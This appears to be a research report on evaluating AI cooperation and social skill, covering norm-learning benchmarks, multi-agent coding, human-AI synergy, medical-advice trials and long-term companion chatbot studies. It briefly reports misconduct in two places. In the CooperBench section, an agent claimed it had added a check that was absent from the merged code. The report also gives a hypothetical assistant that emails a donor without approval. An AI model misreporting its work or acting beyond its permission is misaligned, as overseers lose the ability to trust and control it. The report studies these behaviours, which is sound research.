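Task success is the share of the two goals that the newcomer completes. Joint success is 1 if the newcomer completes both goals without a violation, and 0 otherwise. The table gives averages for the café.

| Newcomer | Task success | Joint success |
|---|---|---|
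| Claude Opus 5 | 95.7% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.3% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.3% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 38.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 99.7% | 90.7% |
| Planning program that ignores the norm | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| People (best performance on each norm) | 100.0% | 88.0% |

It follows from these figures that Claude Opus 5 finished both goals but broke the norm in between 36% and 40% of episodes. Its joint success fell only slightly in unfamiliar layouts, to 51.3%, so it could usually apply what it had learned to them.

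The two scores also rank the models differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed more of its goals than GPT-5.6 Sol but had a much lower joint success rate. The 11-point gap between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is less certain. The three café episodes for each norm all use the same learned belief, so the results are closer to 50 independent trials than 150, and the gap could be due to chance.

Telling GPT-5.6 Sol the norm more than doubled its joint success, so most of its failures came from not working out the norm. The human figures show that people can solve the task, but they overstate typical performance because Li and colleagues reported only the best result for each norm. Fifty people each attempted two of the 25 norms.

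### What the models learned from

The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then mostly stopped improving, although the models kept breaking norms. Beliefs improved most after the newcomer's own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after other agents' permitted moves. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It saw other agents break this nonexistent rule 173 times without a sanction, but revised this belief only after it was penalized itself. The human participants reported relying mainly on watching others, or on both watching others and their own experience.

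Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model to choose permitted actions and judge whether other agents' moves broke the norm. Its joint success on norms it hadn't seen in training rose from 0% to 13.7%, but it still barely revised its beliefs after watching other agents.

A model might succeed at NormGym by copying the other agents without working out what the community enforces. To test this, the researchers took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 100% and gave all the background agents an irrelevant habit that was never sanctioned, such as pausing after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol kept 100% joint success on six of the norms but scored lower on the other two, both of which prohibited using a particular door. In one case, it took the pauses as evidence of rules about queueing and giving way, and missed the rule about the door.

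This control rules out the explanation that GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on those six norms only by following the most noticeable pattern, but it doesn't rule out copying in general. The test covered one model on norms it had already mastered. The score also counts only violations of the real norm, so a newcomer that followed the norm and also copied the pauses could still score 100%.

Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, measured copying directly and found a lot of it. In the experiment, a newcomer joins a group of AI agents discussing difficult exam questions. The group's norm might be to include a particular symbol in every message. If the newcomer breaks the norm, the others reply only "No response", and the newcomer loses the benefit of their reasoning. Hadfield is a co-author of both studies.

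A newcomer that had only a memory of earlier discussions mostly failed to learn the norms. Adding a component that inferred the norm and edited the newcomer's messages helped considerably. But when individual agents also had harmless habits, such as using an invented word, the newcomer copied the habits along with the norm. Models that followed the norm better also copied the habits more.

Wynn and colleagues then limited messages to 200 words and introduced habits that used up space, such as writing a sonnet before answering. Accuracy and norm-following both fell in nearly every configuration. They had expected a normatively competent newcomer to drop the sonnets and keep the norm, and they cite studies in which children copied fewer unnecessary actions when copying had a downside.

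The two studies are compatible. GPT-5.6 Sol could identify some enforced rules despite a distracting habit, while the systems in the discussion groups often followed the enforced rule but also copied everything else. A measure of normative competence needs to penalize unnecessary copying, or a system that is merely very good at imitation will appear socially perceptive.

### Two agents sharing one piece of software

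Agents also have to coordinate when there is no established group to learn from. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) assigns two coding agents different features of the same program. The agents work on separate copies and can message each other. Software then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. Each of the 652 tasks has a joint solution.

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 25% of tasks when two agents worked together, about half the rate of a single agent assigned both features. Messages took up as much as 20% of the agents' steps. They significantly reduced conflicts between edits for most models but didn't significantly raise any model's success rate. In one failed run, the agents agreed on which lines each would edit but never discussed the values their code should use.

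Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42% of cases, an agent had clearly told its partner what it was doing, but the partner acted as if it hadn't been told. In 32%, an agent broke a commitment. One promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had finished, but the check was missing from the merged program. In the other 26%, the agents communicated poorly, for example by not answering a direct question.

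The models tested in CooperBench date from 2025, but newer ones have similar trouble. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a related benchmark called ParallACT. In its conflicting tasks, two developers want changes to the same code. One might want a list sorted without regard to capital letters, while the other wants an option to reverse the order. If each agent rewrites the sorting line for its own developer, combining their edits fails, although one line could do both. In its complementary tasks, the agents' code has to fit together, which it won't if, for example, one agent writes a function that returns a list when the other's code needs a dictionary.

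| Claude Opus 4.8, tasks solved | Conflicting | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two at once, aware but unable to communicate | 26% | 60% |
| Two at once, sending messages | 20% | 63% |
| Two at once, messaging and given both requests | 56% | 83% |

The single agent doesn't need to coordinate, and it also has the advantage of starting with both requests. The arrangement in the last row removes most of this second advantage, and two agents then do nearly as well as one. The agents in the row above could have gained the same information by forwarding their instructions to each other at the start. Their low score suggests that they failed to exchange the right information or to act on it. On conflicting tasks, the arrangement in the last row cost 2.7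 times as much as using one agent, partly because each agent could end up working on both requests.

In 92% of the single agent's failures, its code didn't do what the tests required. But when two agents working at once failed on conflicting tasks, 58% of the failures were cases where each agent's code passed its own tests but no combination of the two passed the joint tests. A task benchmark that scored each agent separately would have counted both agents as successful in those cases.

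Some agents agreed on a correct joint design and still failed, because their edits differed in details such as variable names or because each left the merging to the other. When the second agent could see the history of the first one's edits, it overwrote its partner's work in 30% of hand-offs, up from 15%, often because it took the earlier edits for mistakes.

In a CooperBench experiment with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Coordination problems may not explain the whole drop. If each extra agent adds another feature that has to work, and each feature has the same independent chance of working, success would fall to about 57% with three agents and 47% with four even if coordination got no harder. *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests planning by teams of simulated robots, found a smaller decline, from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with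 four.

### Unfamiliar partners and repeated games

CooperBench, in its main results, and ParallACT pair agents that run the same model. Two copies of a model may cooperate well because they share arbitrary habits. For example, if both always step to the left in a corridor, they will never collide, but either may collide with a stranger who steps to the right.

Melting Pot, which DeepMind introduced in 2021, tests agents in games with partners they didn't meet in training. The Concordia contest of 2024 applied the same idea to language-model agents in written social scenarios.

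Other researchers have had language models play repeated games from economics. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Repeating the game lets players reward or punish earlier choices. *Playing repeated games with large language models*, by Akata and colleagues, found that GPT-4 never cooperated again after its partner defected once. GPT-4 also did poorly in a game where the fair solution was to take turns getting the preferred outcome.

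A single round can't test this kind of reciprocity. *Exploit or conform?* (2026) studied how prompts about social norms change the choices of three models in one-shot games. It argues that models should respond to social context without becoming volatile, a reasonable standard for repeated games too.

### Trust as a number

In CrucibleBench's *Old Worlds for New Agents*, the partners are four characters in a text adventure. Each has trust and suspicion levels from 0 to 100, which change depending on what the model says and does. In one run, GPT-5.4 found a signet ring in a barracks, returned it to the captain and asked him for a recommendation to join the Watch. It reached the required trust level of 75 on turn 14 of a possible 50.

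The researchers ran 13 models 50 times each, and the 650 runs cost about $100. Software could detect some failures without an automated judge. Leading models addressed the same character eight or more times in 14% to 66% of runs, depending on the model, which the researchers treat as repeating an approach that isn't working.

The overall ranking was much less dependable. It relied partly on a language model that classified the dialogue, and minimizing that model's role moved Gemini 3.1 Pro from third place to ninth. CrucibleBench is a proof of concept, and its developers say it is neither a validated measure of social intelligence nor a definitive leaderboard.

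### Learning the partner or cooperating with it

The main objection to fixed artificial partners is that they reward learning how the environment works more than they reward cooperation. A CrucibleBench character's trust is a number governed by rules, so a model can succeed by finding out which actions raise it.

Suppose that in a repeated game, mutual cooperation earns each player 3 points a round, mutual defection earns each 1, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets nothing. Over ten rounds with a partner programmed to always cooperate, a model earns 30 points by cooperating and 50 by defecting. If the partner starts by cooperating and then copies the model's previous move, cooperating still earns 30 but always defecting earns 14. A model that just maximizes its score would look exploitative with the first partner and cooperative with the second.

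NormGym has a milder form of this problem. Its norms never change, its sanctions are immediate and always correct, and its background agents can't be persuaded or offended. Working out the norm is therefore like solving a puzzle with a hidden rule. The models' reliance on their own penalties fits this interpretation, since trial and error would work the same way with no other agents present. Evaluators could test this by rewriting the episodes so that the red X marks a mechanical fault instead of disapproval. If scores stayed the same, NormGym would be measuring rule learning in general.

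Artificial partners give evaluators more control than a real office would allow. Because the evaluators wrote the norm, a program can identify every violation without a judge. They can also tell the newcomer the norm to separate ignorance from disobedience, or add an irrelevant habit while keeping everything else the same. CooperBench and ParallACT allow less of this control because both partners are models that respond to each other, but they still have a clear test of whether the combined work succeeds.

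High scores with scripted partners are weak evidence of cooperation, because real groups give noisier signals and sometimes disagree about their own rules. Low scores are more informative about whether a model can learn by watching, since NormGym makes the evidence of the norm unusually clear. But they may exaggerate the trouble a model would have at work, because NormGym gives the newcomer no way to ask what the norm is, while at work it could ask a colleague. When GPT-5.6 Sol was told the norm, its joint success rose from 44.0% to 90.7%.

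## Experiments with people working alongside AI

Experiments in which real people work with an AI system don't depend on how well a simulated partner imitates a person. Haupt and Brynjolfsson call these experiments centaur evaluations and want to see more of them. They are expensive, so most last a single sitting and cover only a few AI systems. If researchers also test the system alone on the same problems, they can check whether its solo score predicted how well it would do with people.

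### Early experiments with games and language models

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll et al., 2019) used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen and a score. They put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve it. Some of the AI agents trained by playing with copies of themselves, and these scored highly with their copies but much worse with people. An agent trained this way learns to rely on a partner that moves as it would, so it may wait at a counter for an onion that a person is carrying round the other side. Agents that trained with a model of human play, built from recordings of people, coordinated better with people.

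Two years later, Siu and co-authors studied Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and help each other with a limited number of hints. Their 29 participants played with a program that followed fixed rules and with an agent that had learned the game. Participants clearly preferred the rule-based partner, although team scores did not differ significantly. With so few participants, the two partners may still have differed in strength.

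In 2022, Lee and co-authors introduced HALIE, a framework for evaluating interaction between people and language models. It covered five types of task, including question answering and crosswords. The model that performed best on its own did not always perform best with a user.

### Augmentation and synergy

Synergy compares a team's performance with that of whichever partner does better alone. Augmentation is the team's gain over the person working alone.

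Suppose a person working alone scores 60 on a test, the AI alone scores 75, and together they score 72. Augmentation is +12 and synergy is −3. The person has good reason to use the AI, but would have scored three points higher by letting the AI do the whole test.

The team loses those three points when the person chooses between two answers. Suppose the test has 100 questions. Both partners get 45 right, only the AI gets another 30, only the person gets another 15, and both miss the last 10. Someone who could always tell which answer was correct would score 90, and someone who always accepted the AI's answer would score 75. A score of 72 means the person chose correctly on 27 of the 45 questions that only one partner got right, or 60%. Synergy would require choosing correctly on more than 30 of those 45, or 67%.

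If a person knows only that the AI is more accurate overall, their best option is to follow it every time. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) cites a mathematical result showing that synergy is generally impossible if the rule for combining answers uses only overall accuracy. The person also needs some sign of which questions the AI is likely to get wrong.

Before the latest experiments, the main evidence on synergy was a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. According to *The Human-AI Collaboration Paradox*, a summary of the work, teams usually did better than the person alone (augmentation), but on average they did worse than the better of the two partners alone, so synergy was rare. Neuroscience News' *When Human-AI Teams Thrive and When They Don't* adds that AI alone outperformed teams at making decisions, while teams did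 well at creating content. One likely reason is that a writer can keep the good parts of an AI's draft and rewrite the rest, whereas someone making a decision usually has to accept or reject the AI's whole answer.

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the same experiments, recording whether each gave participants practice trials or feedback on their results. It argues that people have to learn when to rely on the AI, especially when they and the AI are good at different kinds of cases. A participant who never finds out which answers were right has little chance of learning this.

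Synergy does appear in some settings, such as the word-guessing game in *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, where groups that mixed people and AI agents did better than groups of either kind alone. The game scored each guess by how close its meaning was to a hidden word, and players saw the best guess so far. The scoring therefore separated good contributions from bad ones, the step at which the person in the example above lost three points.

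### Benchmark questions turned into conversations

HALIE's question-answering study used only 30 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) used 396, covering physics, moral judgments and three levels of mathematics. In its main study, 650 people recruited online each answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot, and earned a 10-cent bonus for every correct answer. The chatbot was either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Some participants had to give their own answer before each chat, while others could use the chatbot immediately.

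The researchers also gave every question to both models 50 times without a user. When a model had to reply with a single letter, a common format for benchmarks, its accuracy on each subject differed from its users' accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points. When it could reply freely, the difference fell to 10 points. The answer format therefore accounted for about half of the apparent gap between benchmark and use.

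On mathematics, people using GPT-4o did better than people alone but worse than GPT-4o alone, which is positive augmentation with negative synergy. Llama-3.1-8B did not lose accuracy in the same way when people used it. Chang and colleagues' explanation is that users lower accuracy by asking vaguer questions than those in a benchmark, but raise it by catching some of the model's mistakes, and the weaker model makes more of them.

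GPT-4o was 25 points more accurate than Llama-3.1-8B when the models answered without users. When people used the models, the gap was 9 points if they consulted the chatbot immediately and 5 if they first answered on their own. GPT-4o ranked higher in every case, but its lead was about three to five times larger without users. A comparison of two models can't show how reliably solo accuracy would predict the ranking of a dozen similar models when people use them.

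The model's solo accuracy was also a poor predictor of how accurately people using it answered individual questions, with a correlation of about 0.45. If the questions had been equally hard in both settings, the correlation would have been at least 0.88, even with random variation. Adding people's unaided accuracy as a second predictor raised the correlation to only 0.55 for people who answered before using the model and 0.63 for the others.

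The transcripts, which GPT-4o classified, help to explain this. Only 34% of conversations followed the pattern a benchmark assumes, in which the user enters the question almost word for word and submits the model's answer. Chang and colleagues also examined more than 300 conversations that ended in a wrong answer to a question GPT-4o had always answered correctly on its own. GPT-4o had given the correct answer in only 36% of them. In 69%, the user's first message was not a close copy of the question, and often left out a fact needed to solve the problem. A system that asked for the missing fact might have led some of these users to the correct answer.

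Talking with the chatbot led participants who had answered first to correct 54% of their wrong answers and abandon 10% of their right ones. At those rates, someone who gets 60 of 100 questions right alone would lose 6 right answers, gain about 22, and finish with about 76.

Chang and colleagues then trained a simulated user on part of the data. On new questions, its accuracy correlated with real users' accuracy at 0.63 to 0.65, up from about 0.4 before training. The untrained version failed to reproduce human mistakes, so it greatly overestimated how well people would do.

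### Medical advice for the public

The difference between solo and joint results was larger in a randomized trial of medical advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults everyday scenarios that doctors had written. Participants chose a level of care, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website.

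Given the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. Compared with a control group that could search the web, they chose the right care about as often and were significantly worse at naming conditions.

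| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Relevant conditions each participant listed (95% interval for the average) | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 |

The control group averaged between 0.55 and 0.67 relevant conditions.

Participants often left out symptoms, so the models had less to work with. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the first message was incomplete, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. Participants also failed to pick out the models' better suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is little better than picking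 from the models' suggestions at random.

The models also responded inconsistently. Two users sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Of the three models, Command R+ scored lowest at naming conditions when tested alone. It mentioned a relevant condition most often in conversation, although the margins of error overlap, but its users still listed the fewest. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the solo scores did not predict a drop this large.

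Some of the drop may come from the scoring. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, and a model that listed more would have had more chances to include a relevant one. The choice of care allows a fairer comparison, because each scenario has one right answer. The drop on that choice was about 12 points or more, compared with at least 60 for naming conditions.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They scored the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, and these scores were largely uncorrelated with performance in the trial. Simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real participants. The scenarios where naming conditions was hard for simulated patients were not the ones where it was hard for people, though there was a weak relationship for choosing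 care.

Doctors have this problem too. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with a language model did only slightly better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

The trial took place between August and October 2024, so its models are now old. Newer models do better on medical tests, but Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether this would help users or only widen the gap between test scores and users' results. They point out that doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms matter. A model that interviewed users this way could recover some of the missing symptoms, but an exam question that lists every symptom can't test whether a model would do so.

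### Estimating a person's ability with AI

Some people get much more out of the same chatbot than others. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) built a statistical model that separates the ability to work with AI from the ability to solve problems alone. They used results from 667 people who worked on reasoning tasks with and without AI.

Their approach extends item response theory, which test designers use to estimate people's abilities and the difficulty of questions at the same time. In its simplest form, the probability that person i answers question j correctly alone is

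P(alone) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − bⱼ)))

where θᵢ is the person's solo ability and bⱼ is the question's difficulty. Estimating the difficulty matters because a person might otherwise appear to work well with AI only because they happened to get easier questions with it.

For answers given with AI, Riedl and Weidmann estimate a separate ability, κᵢ, along with the ability of the AI system. A simplified version of this part is

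P(with AI) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(κᵢ + αₘ − bⱼ)))

where αₘ represents AI system m. Suppose Ana has θ = 1 and κ = 0.2, Ben has θ = 0 and κ = 1, the AI has α = 1, and a question has difficulty 0.5. Alone, Ana has a 62% chance of answering correctly and Ben has 38%. With the AI, Ana has 67% and Ben has 82%. A test of their unaided ability would pick the wrong person for a job that involves using AI.

In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), treating θ and κ as separate abilities raised the expected log predictive density, which measures how well a statistical model predicts new data, by 50.9 with a standard error of 10.2. This is strong evidence that the two abilities differ, but they could still be closely related, as people's height and arm length are.

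People with better theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know and think, did better when working with AI but not when working alone. This fits the ChatBench transcripts, since a user who realizes that the chatbot can't see the question is more likely to include all the facts. For people with a theory-of-mind score of zero, the estimated gain from AI was close to zero (−0.07), but the interval runs from −0.84 to 0.70, so a substantial benefit or harm can't be ruled out.

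Access to GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points, and access to Llama-3.1-8B raised it by 23. Riedl and Weidmann call these gains synergy, but this report calls them augmentation because they are measured against the person working alone. These gains don't show that the teams outperformed the AI.

People who benefited more from working with AI on questions it could solve also tended to benefit more on questions it couldn't, with a correlation of 0.80, according to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*. Copying the AI's answers would help only on questions it could solve, so the benefits seem to reflect more than copying.

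In the study, κ describes the collaborative ability of 667 people, separate from their solo ability. The study included only two AI systems, too few to estimate these as separate traits for systems.

### Six seconds at a crossing

*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, July 2026) examines coordination that takes seconds, whereas conversation leaves both partners time to think. One player controls a pedestrian and the other a car, approaching the same crossing on fixed paths. They can only speed up, slow down or hold their speed. Each starts with 50 points and loses some for changing speed, and the first to get across earns another 50. A collision leaves the car's player with −100 and the pedestrian's player with −150. A pair does best when one player quickly goes first and the other yields.

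Ninety-six people played 3,456 games with each other, lasting an average of 6.2 seconds. By comparing games with high and low combined scores, Yang and colleagues arrived at three principles:

- Outcome predictability means that both players can soon tell who will go first. A network trained on the human games estimates the probability of each outcome (pedestrian first, car first or collision), and the researchers calculate the entropy, h = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. This is about 1.58 when the three outcomes are equally likely and 0.57 when their probabilities are 90%, 5% and 5%. In the best games it fell early.
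- Value alignment means that the players' attitudes complement each other. The researchers give each player an angle between 0° (concerned only with their own progress) and 90° (concerned only with the other's). In good games the two angles add up to about 90°. Two players at 20° race each other, and two at 80° both hang back.
- Advantage awareness means that the player who starts closer or faster usually goes first. The car also has a general advantage, because the pedestrian loses more in a collision.

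These are norms in a looser sense than NormGym's, because nobody in the game punishes anyone for breaking them. The researchers selected principles associated with high scores, so the principles may just be a good strategy for this game.

Language models respond too slowly to play live, so Yang and colleagues began with an open-loop test, in which the model's partner can't react. They took 6,924 moments from recorded games and let a model take over one player for two seconds while the other continued as recorded. They then estimated how likely the players were to collide and how likely the model's player was to get across first. The table compares five small, fast models with the people they replaced. The basic prompt described only the game, and the norms prompt added the three principles.

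| | Collision risk, basic prompt | Chance of going first, basic prompt | Collision risk, norms prompt | Chance of going first, norms prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Higher | Not higher | Lower | Same |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | Higher | Not higher | Lower | Same |
| Llama-4-Maverick | Higher | Not higher | Lower | Same |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | Higher | Higher | Not higher | Higher |
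| GPT-5.4-Mini | Lower | Lower | Lower | Lower |

The researchers also tried two prompts that had worked in slower games. Asking the model to predict the other player's next move before choosing its own made little difference. Telling it to fear collisions made it safer but too hesitant to go first.

In the closed-loop test, 24 new participants played live against partners that reacted to them. These partners were small networks trained to copy DeepSeek-V4-Flash's decisions under each prompt. No participant therefore played with a language model directly, and the live results cover only one of the five language models. The two players' combined score with the norms version was nearly four times that with the basic version, 51% above the version that predicted the other player's moves, 12% above the risk-averse version, and 43% above the average for human pairs. Human players also earned the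 most with the norms version, an average of 68 points.

The comparison with human pairs is less impressive than it sounds, because the same percentages imply that the risk-averse version also beat them, by about 28%. Collision penalties probably explain much of this. A perfect game earns the pair 150 points and a collision loses them 250, so a pair with nine perfect games and one collision averages only 110 points per game. Any partner that reliably avoids collisions will score well. The human pairs were also different people, from an earlier experiment.

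The norms prompt also included running values for the entropy and both players' angles, and indicated whether the model had an opening advantage. The other prompts included none of this, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the principles from that of better information.

These results can't be compared with a solo score, because crossing an empty road takes no skill. The nearest substitute, the open-loop test, only partly predicted how versions would do with live players. The risk-averse prompt did poorly on the test but came second with live players. The test also understated the value of advantage awareness, which did little to reduce collision risk against a recorded partner. When two identical networks played each other, versions without this principle scored consistently lower, because neither network had a reason to go first while the other waited.

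Yang and colleagues also trained networks to imitate human players and had them play against other networks. The network trained only on the best human games did worse than those trained on a wider range. Their explanation is that it never learned to recover from a bad start, so repair was part of coordinating well in this game too.

### Agreements and trust after the first sitting

None of the recent experiments asked partners to keep an agreement from one day to the next. ChatBench's participants discussed nine separate questions with a chatbot, and those in the medical trial worked through at most two scenarios. Yang and colleagues rotated partners in their human games to prevent players from learning to return each other's favors.

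A longer laboratory session would solve only part of this problem. Suppose an assistant emails a donor without the charity manager's approval, then apologizes. An experiment could stage this in an hour and record whether the manager accepts the apology. It couldn't show whether, six weeks later, the assistant still asked for approval before sending emails, or whether the manager had stopped checking every one. Trust that returns because the assistant has kept its word for weeks may also be quite different from a rating she gives five minutes after an apology.

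For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who run human uplift studies. The experts said that users' skill with AI keeps changing, and that a control group without AI gets harder to define as AI tools become part of ordinary work. Someone who has consulted a chatbot every week since 2024 might now describe their symptoms more fully than the participants in the medical trial did, or might have got used to accepting its first suggestion.

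The studies that the experts discussed had a median of 110 participants. A study that splits 110 people into two equal groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation, so it would often miss smaller differences between two assistants. In a longer study, researchers can use a fixed version of the model so that updates don't interfere, but by the end the participants may be the only people still using that version.

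## Experiments that follow people after use and over weeks

In a few randomized trials, people have talked to the same AI system for three or four weeks. In other experiments, researchers have tested people right after taking the AI away. Both designs can show how an interaction affects the person, not just what the person produces with help. In the longer trials, people often grew attached to a friendly system without any measurable benefit to their health or habits.

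### An exercise adviser called Laura

This research predates conversational language models. *Establishing and Maintaining Long-Term Human-Computer Relationships* (Bickmore and Picard, 2005) describes a month-long trial of an animated exercise adviser called Laura, which people used at home for about ten minutes a day. Laura spoke in a synthetic voice, and participants replied by picking phrases from a menu.

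Bickmore and Picard randomly assigned 101 people to three groups. One group used a relational version of Laura that made small talk, joked, expressed sympathy and referred back to earlier conversations. For example, if a user said she liked exercising with a friend, Laura could mention it on a later day. The second group used a version without these behaviors, and the control group had no adviser. All three groups recorded their exercise and could read advice about walking.

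Participants who used Laura also filled in the Working Alliance Inventory, a questionnaire that psychotherapy researchers had developed to assess how well a therapist and a client work together. Its 36 statements cover three things:

- Agreement on goals is whether the partners want the same outcome. One statement is "Laura perceives accurately what my goals are."
- Agreement on tasks is whether they accept the same way of getting there. Someone who thinks that Laura's requests don't make sense scores low.
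- Bond is how much they like and trust each other. One statement is "My relationship with Laura is very important to me."

A user can score high on one part and low on another. For example, someone with a bad knee might like Laura and want to get fitter, but think walking 10,000 steps a day is the wrong way to do it.

In psychotherapy, higher alliance scores are associated with better results, such as more days without alcohol among people treated for alcoholism, so the inventory had some criterion validity for human therapists. The trial could show whether a better alliance with software was also associated with more exercise.

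| | Laura without relational behaviors | Relational Laura |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on goals, day 27 (1–7) | 4.86 | 4.86 |
| Agreement on tasks, day 27 (1–7) | 5.11 | 5.21 |
| Bond, day 27 (1–7) | 4.33 | 4.64 |
| Users who chose a sentimental farewell | 35% | 69% |
| Moderate activity, days 22–30 (minutes a day) | 41.1 | 38.9 |

The two versions differed significantly only on the bond part of the inventory. Users of the relational version were also more eager to continue working with Laura, and more of them ended the last session by telling her they would miss her instead of just saying "Bye." But they didn't exercise more. The control group, which had no adviser, averaged 39.1 minutes a day.

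Activity varied too much between people for a trial this small to rule out a modest benefit. The relational behaviors could plausibly have changed activity by anything from 12 fewer minutes a day to 7 more. Bickmore and Picard suggest that a stronger bond may not change behavior without more agreement on tasks and goals.

Either adviser may have helped the least active people. In this subgroup, users of the two versions combined averaged 5.66 days with at least 30 minutes of exercise in the final week, compared with 3.36 days in the control group. This evidence is weaker because Bickmore and Picard chose the subgroup after the study had started. Any benefit also faded quickly, as 63% of those who finished the study were no more active two weeks after the program ended than before it began.

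Most of the people interviewed said the conversations had become repetitive during the month. A few said this had made them less motivated to exercise, which a one-session test could not have revealed.

### Four weeks of daily chatbot use

More recent trials measure effects on people's lives outside the conversation. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 participants to talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each participant to one of nine conditions, which combined text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice with personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that harms the user.

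In the March 2025 version of the paper, participants who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, after adjustment for their initial scores. The researchers randomized the voice and the topic, but participants decided how long to talk, so this result doesn't establish that longer use caused the harm. For example, someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to the chatbot more as a result.

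The differences between randomized conditions were small. After adjustment for time spent, voice users were slightly less lonely (by about a twentieth of a standard deviation) and less dependent than text users. The adjustment makes this comparison hard to interpret, because the engaging voice led people to talk for longer (6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 for text). If longer conversations made people lonelier, adjusting for time would remove part of the voice's harmful effect from the comparison.

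Average loneliness decreased slightly over the month. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the time of year could explain the decrease, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge.

The transcripts are a reason to be careful with scores for warmth. A language model classified 47% of the chatbot's text messages as empathetic, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral voice. Counting empathetic replies would have ranked text first, yet its users ended up slightly lonelier and more dependent at typical levels of use. This analysis was exploratory, and typing differs from speaking in many other ways, so it can't show that empathy caused the worse outcomes.

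### Liking a system less and wanting it more

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied warmth more precisely. They trained a steering vector, a list of numbers that shifts a model's behavior when software adds it to the model's internal calculations:

h′ = h + λv

Here h is Llama-3.1-70B's internal representation of the text, v is the steering vector, and λ sets its strength. A positive λ made the model more relationship-seeking. It joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed personal interest in the user. A negative λ made it colder and more formal.

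The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of five versions of the model, with strengths from −1 to +1. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomized whether people discussed emotional topics or politics, and whether the model could use their earlier conversations. In a separate study, 1,506 people had just one conversation and were surveyed a month later.

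Kirk and colleagues distinguish liking an experience from wanting more of it, since the two can differ when people become dependent on something. At the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points, because people had come to find the relationship-seeking versions less engaging and the relationship-avoiding ones more so. A developer who relied on ratings from a single session would have overestimated the lasting advantage of a relationship-seeking style by a factor of nearly three.

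Attachment changed in the opposite direction. Sadness when conversations ended was about 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions and rose faster. Much of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Participants felt less understood by the AI as the weeks passed, especially with the relationship-seeking versions. Users of these versions were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

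At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. The rate in the single-conversation study was about 28%, calculated from the published odds ratio, but the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two studies. Saying goodbye is an imperfect sign of attachment, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. Of those people, 15.8% felt worse afterwards.

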